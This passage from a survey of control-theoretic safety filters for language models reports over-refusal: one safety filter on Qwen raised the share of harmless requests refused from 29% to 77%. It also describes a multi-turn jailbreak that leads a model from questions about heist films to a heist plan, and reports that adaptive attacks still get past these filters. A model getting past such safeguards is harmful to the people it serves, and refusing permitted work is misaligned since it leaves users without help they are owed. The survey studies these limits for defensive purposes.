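The filter nearly eliminated the familiar attacks, but the adaptive one still worked on Gemma about half the time, with large differences between training runs. On Qwen, strengthening the steering by raising the constant α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success from 25% to 3%. However, it also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 29% to 77% and lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 56% to 38%. Even at α = 0.01, the filter reduced Qwen's score on school mathematics problems from 25% to 13%.

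Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to hidden states, not to the text itself, and depends on whether the learned barriers capture the intended idea of safety.

*RBCBF* combines barrier control with rollback, which returns to an earlier point in the response and generates a different continuation. It treats a harmful ending as the result of risk that builds up over the course of the response. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) also tries to detect an unsafe response before it appears, but uses reachability instead of a barrier function.

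### Conversations that drift

A user can also lead a model towards harm over several turns. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, describe a user who asks about heist films, then about their plots, and finally for a plan to carry out a heist. Each request follows naturally from the last, so a filter that judges one message at a time may miss the shift towards harm.

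The method learns a dynamics model from recorded conversations, in which the user's message is the input and a list of numbers summarises the conversation so far. A language model acting as judge supplies the safety labels. The barrier function accounts for the most dangerous message the user could plausibly send next, and the filter blocks messages that it predicts will lead to harm.

The theorem requires safety against every plausible message, but nobody can list them all. In training, Hu and colleagues assume that the messages in recorded attacks are the worst possible. This assumption fails if a user finds a more effective message.

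### A proof about an idealised model

Some work tries to prove results about the language model's own equations. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* treats a language model as a system that changes continuously, with its tokens as the state. It proves that controlling only the first token is enough to make any function that meets mild conditions a barrier function. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a result of this kind for toxicity classifiers, which holds for almost every choice of the model's weights.

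*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to keep the text a chosen distance from the toxicity threshold. The filter changes the first token, but the toxicity score depends on the last one. The effect is delayed, like the effect of braking on a car's distance from a wall, so the filter also needs a condition on how fast the score is changing.

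Under the theorem, the margin h never falls below the lower of its starting value and a target level. The theorem assumes that the filter acts continuously with no limit on its strength, and that the first token can influence the score throughout the region in question. The "almost every" result does not establish this last assumption for a particular model, because the weights it excludes can differ from state to state.

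Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated model with only two tokens. In 150 trials, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. In 1.3% of the trials, h still fell below the required margin of 0.1, which the theorem rules out. They suggest this happened because the computer updated the filter at intervals instead of continuously. They also say their equations leave out several features of real language models, including separate layers and the random choice of tokens, so the guarantee does not cover any deployed model.

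### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a much broader use of proof. They argue that AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as the infrastructure that already has to meet high safety standards, so developers should have to show that a system is safe if it exceeds some level of risk or capability.

The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and others can check this certificate. The first two parts correspond to the dynamics model and the failure region, but they may have to cover medical advice, financial decisions or software that millions of people use.

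The main objection is that nobody can model the physical and social world precisely enough. To certify a chatbot's medical advice, for example, the world model would have to predict which patients follow it, what other drugs they take and how their bodies react. If the model instead allows for every possible response, no action is provably safe, as in the example of the child with the metal bowl.

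Supporters can reply that the world model need not predict everything. It has to cover only what affects the specification, and it can express uncertainty, so that the certificate limits the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. But that limit also depends on the model. If harm has a probability of at most ε when the model is right, and the model is wrong with probability δ, then

probability of harm ≤ ε + δ.

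If a certificate limits the probability of failure to ε = one in a million, but its model has a 1% chance of being wrong, it supports an overall limit of only about 1%. Reducing ε further would hardly change this. The developer would need better evidence that the model is accurate, which the proof cannot provide.

Another reply is to restrict the system to a domain that people can model well. In the simple case of the shopping cart, an agent that can remove at most five of 12 items can produce only 1,586 results, and a program can check whether any of them meets the budget. The proof would still not cover a delivery charge that the shop adds at checkout. Restricting the domain also removes much of a general-purpose agent's usefulness, and the certificate no longer holds if the agent can act outside that domain.

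Specifying harm is difficult even with a perfect world model. A shopping agent can keep a cart under budget by removing the user's medicine. Some harms depend on the person, such as an allergic reaction to a common food, and others appear only years later. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and whoever writes a mathematical specification has to settle those disagreements before the verifier can start. Restricting the domain also helps with this problem, since "stay under $50" is easier to agree on than "do not harm the user", but it does not settle what counts as harm in general.

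### What automated proof changes

Certificates used to be hard to produce because large formal proofs could take specialists years. AI systems can now write long proofs in languages such as Lean, and a small program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. This makes the verifier far more practical than it was in 2024.

A checked proof establishes that its conclusion follows from its premises. Some premises are mathematical, and automated proof can help with those. For example, whether the first token can influence the toxicity score throughout a given region depends on the particular model's weights. Other premises are about the world, such as that text with a low toxicity score harms nobody, or that users will respond only in the ways the designer allowed for. Developers have to establish these by observation and testing, because no calculation on the weights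 can show them.

Faster proofs can make a bad premise easier to overlook. If a world model omits a hazard, the verifier has less to rule out, so a certificate may be easier to obtain than it would be with an accurate model.
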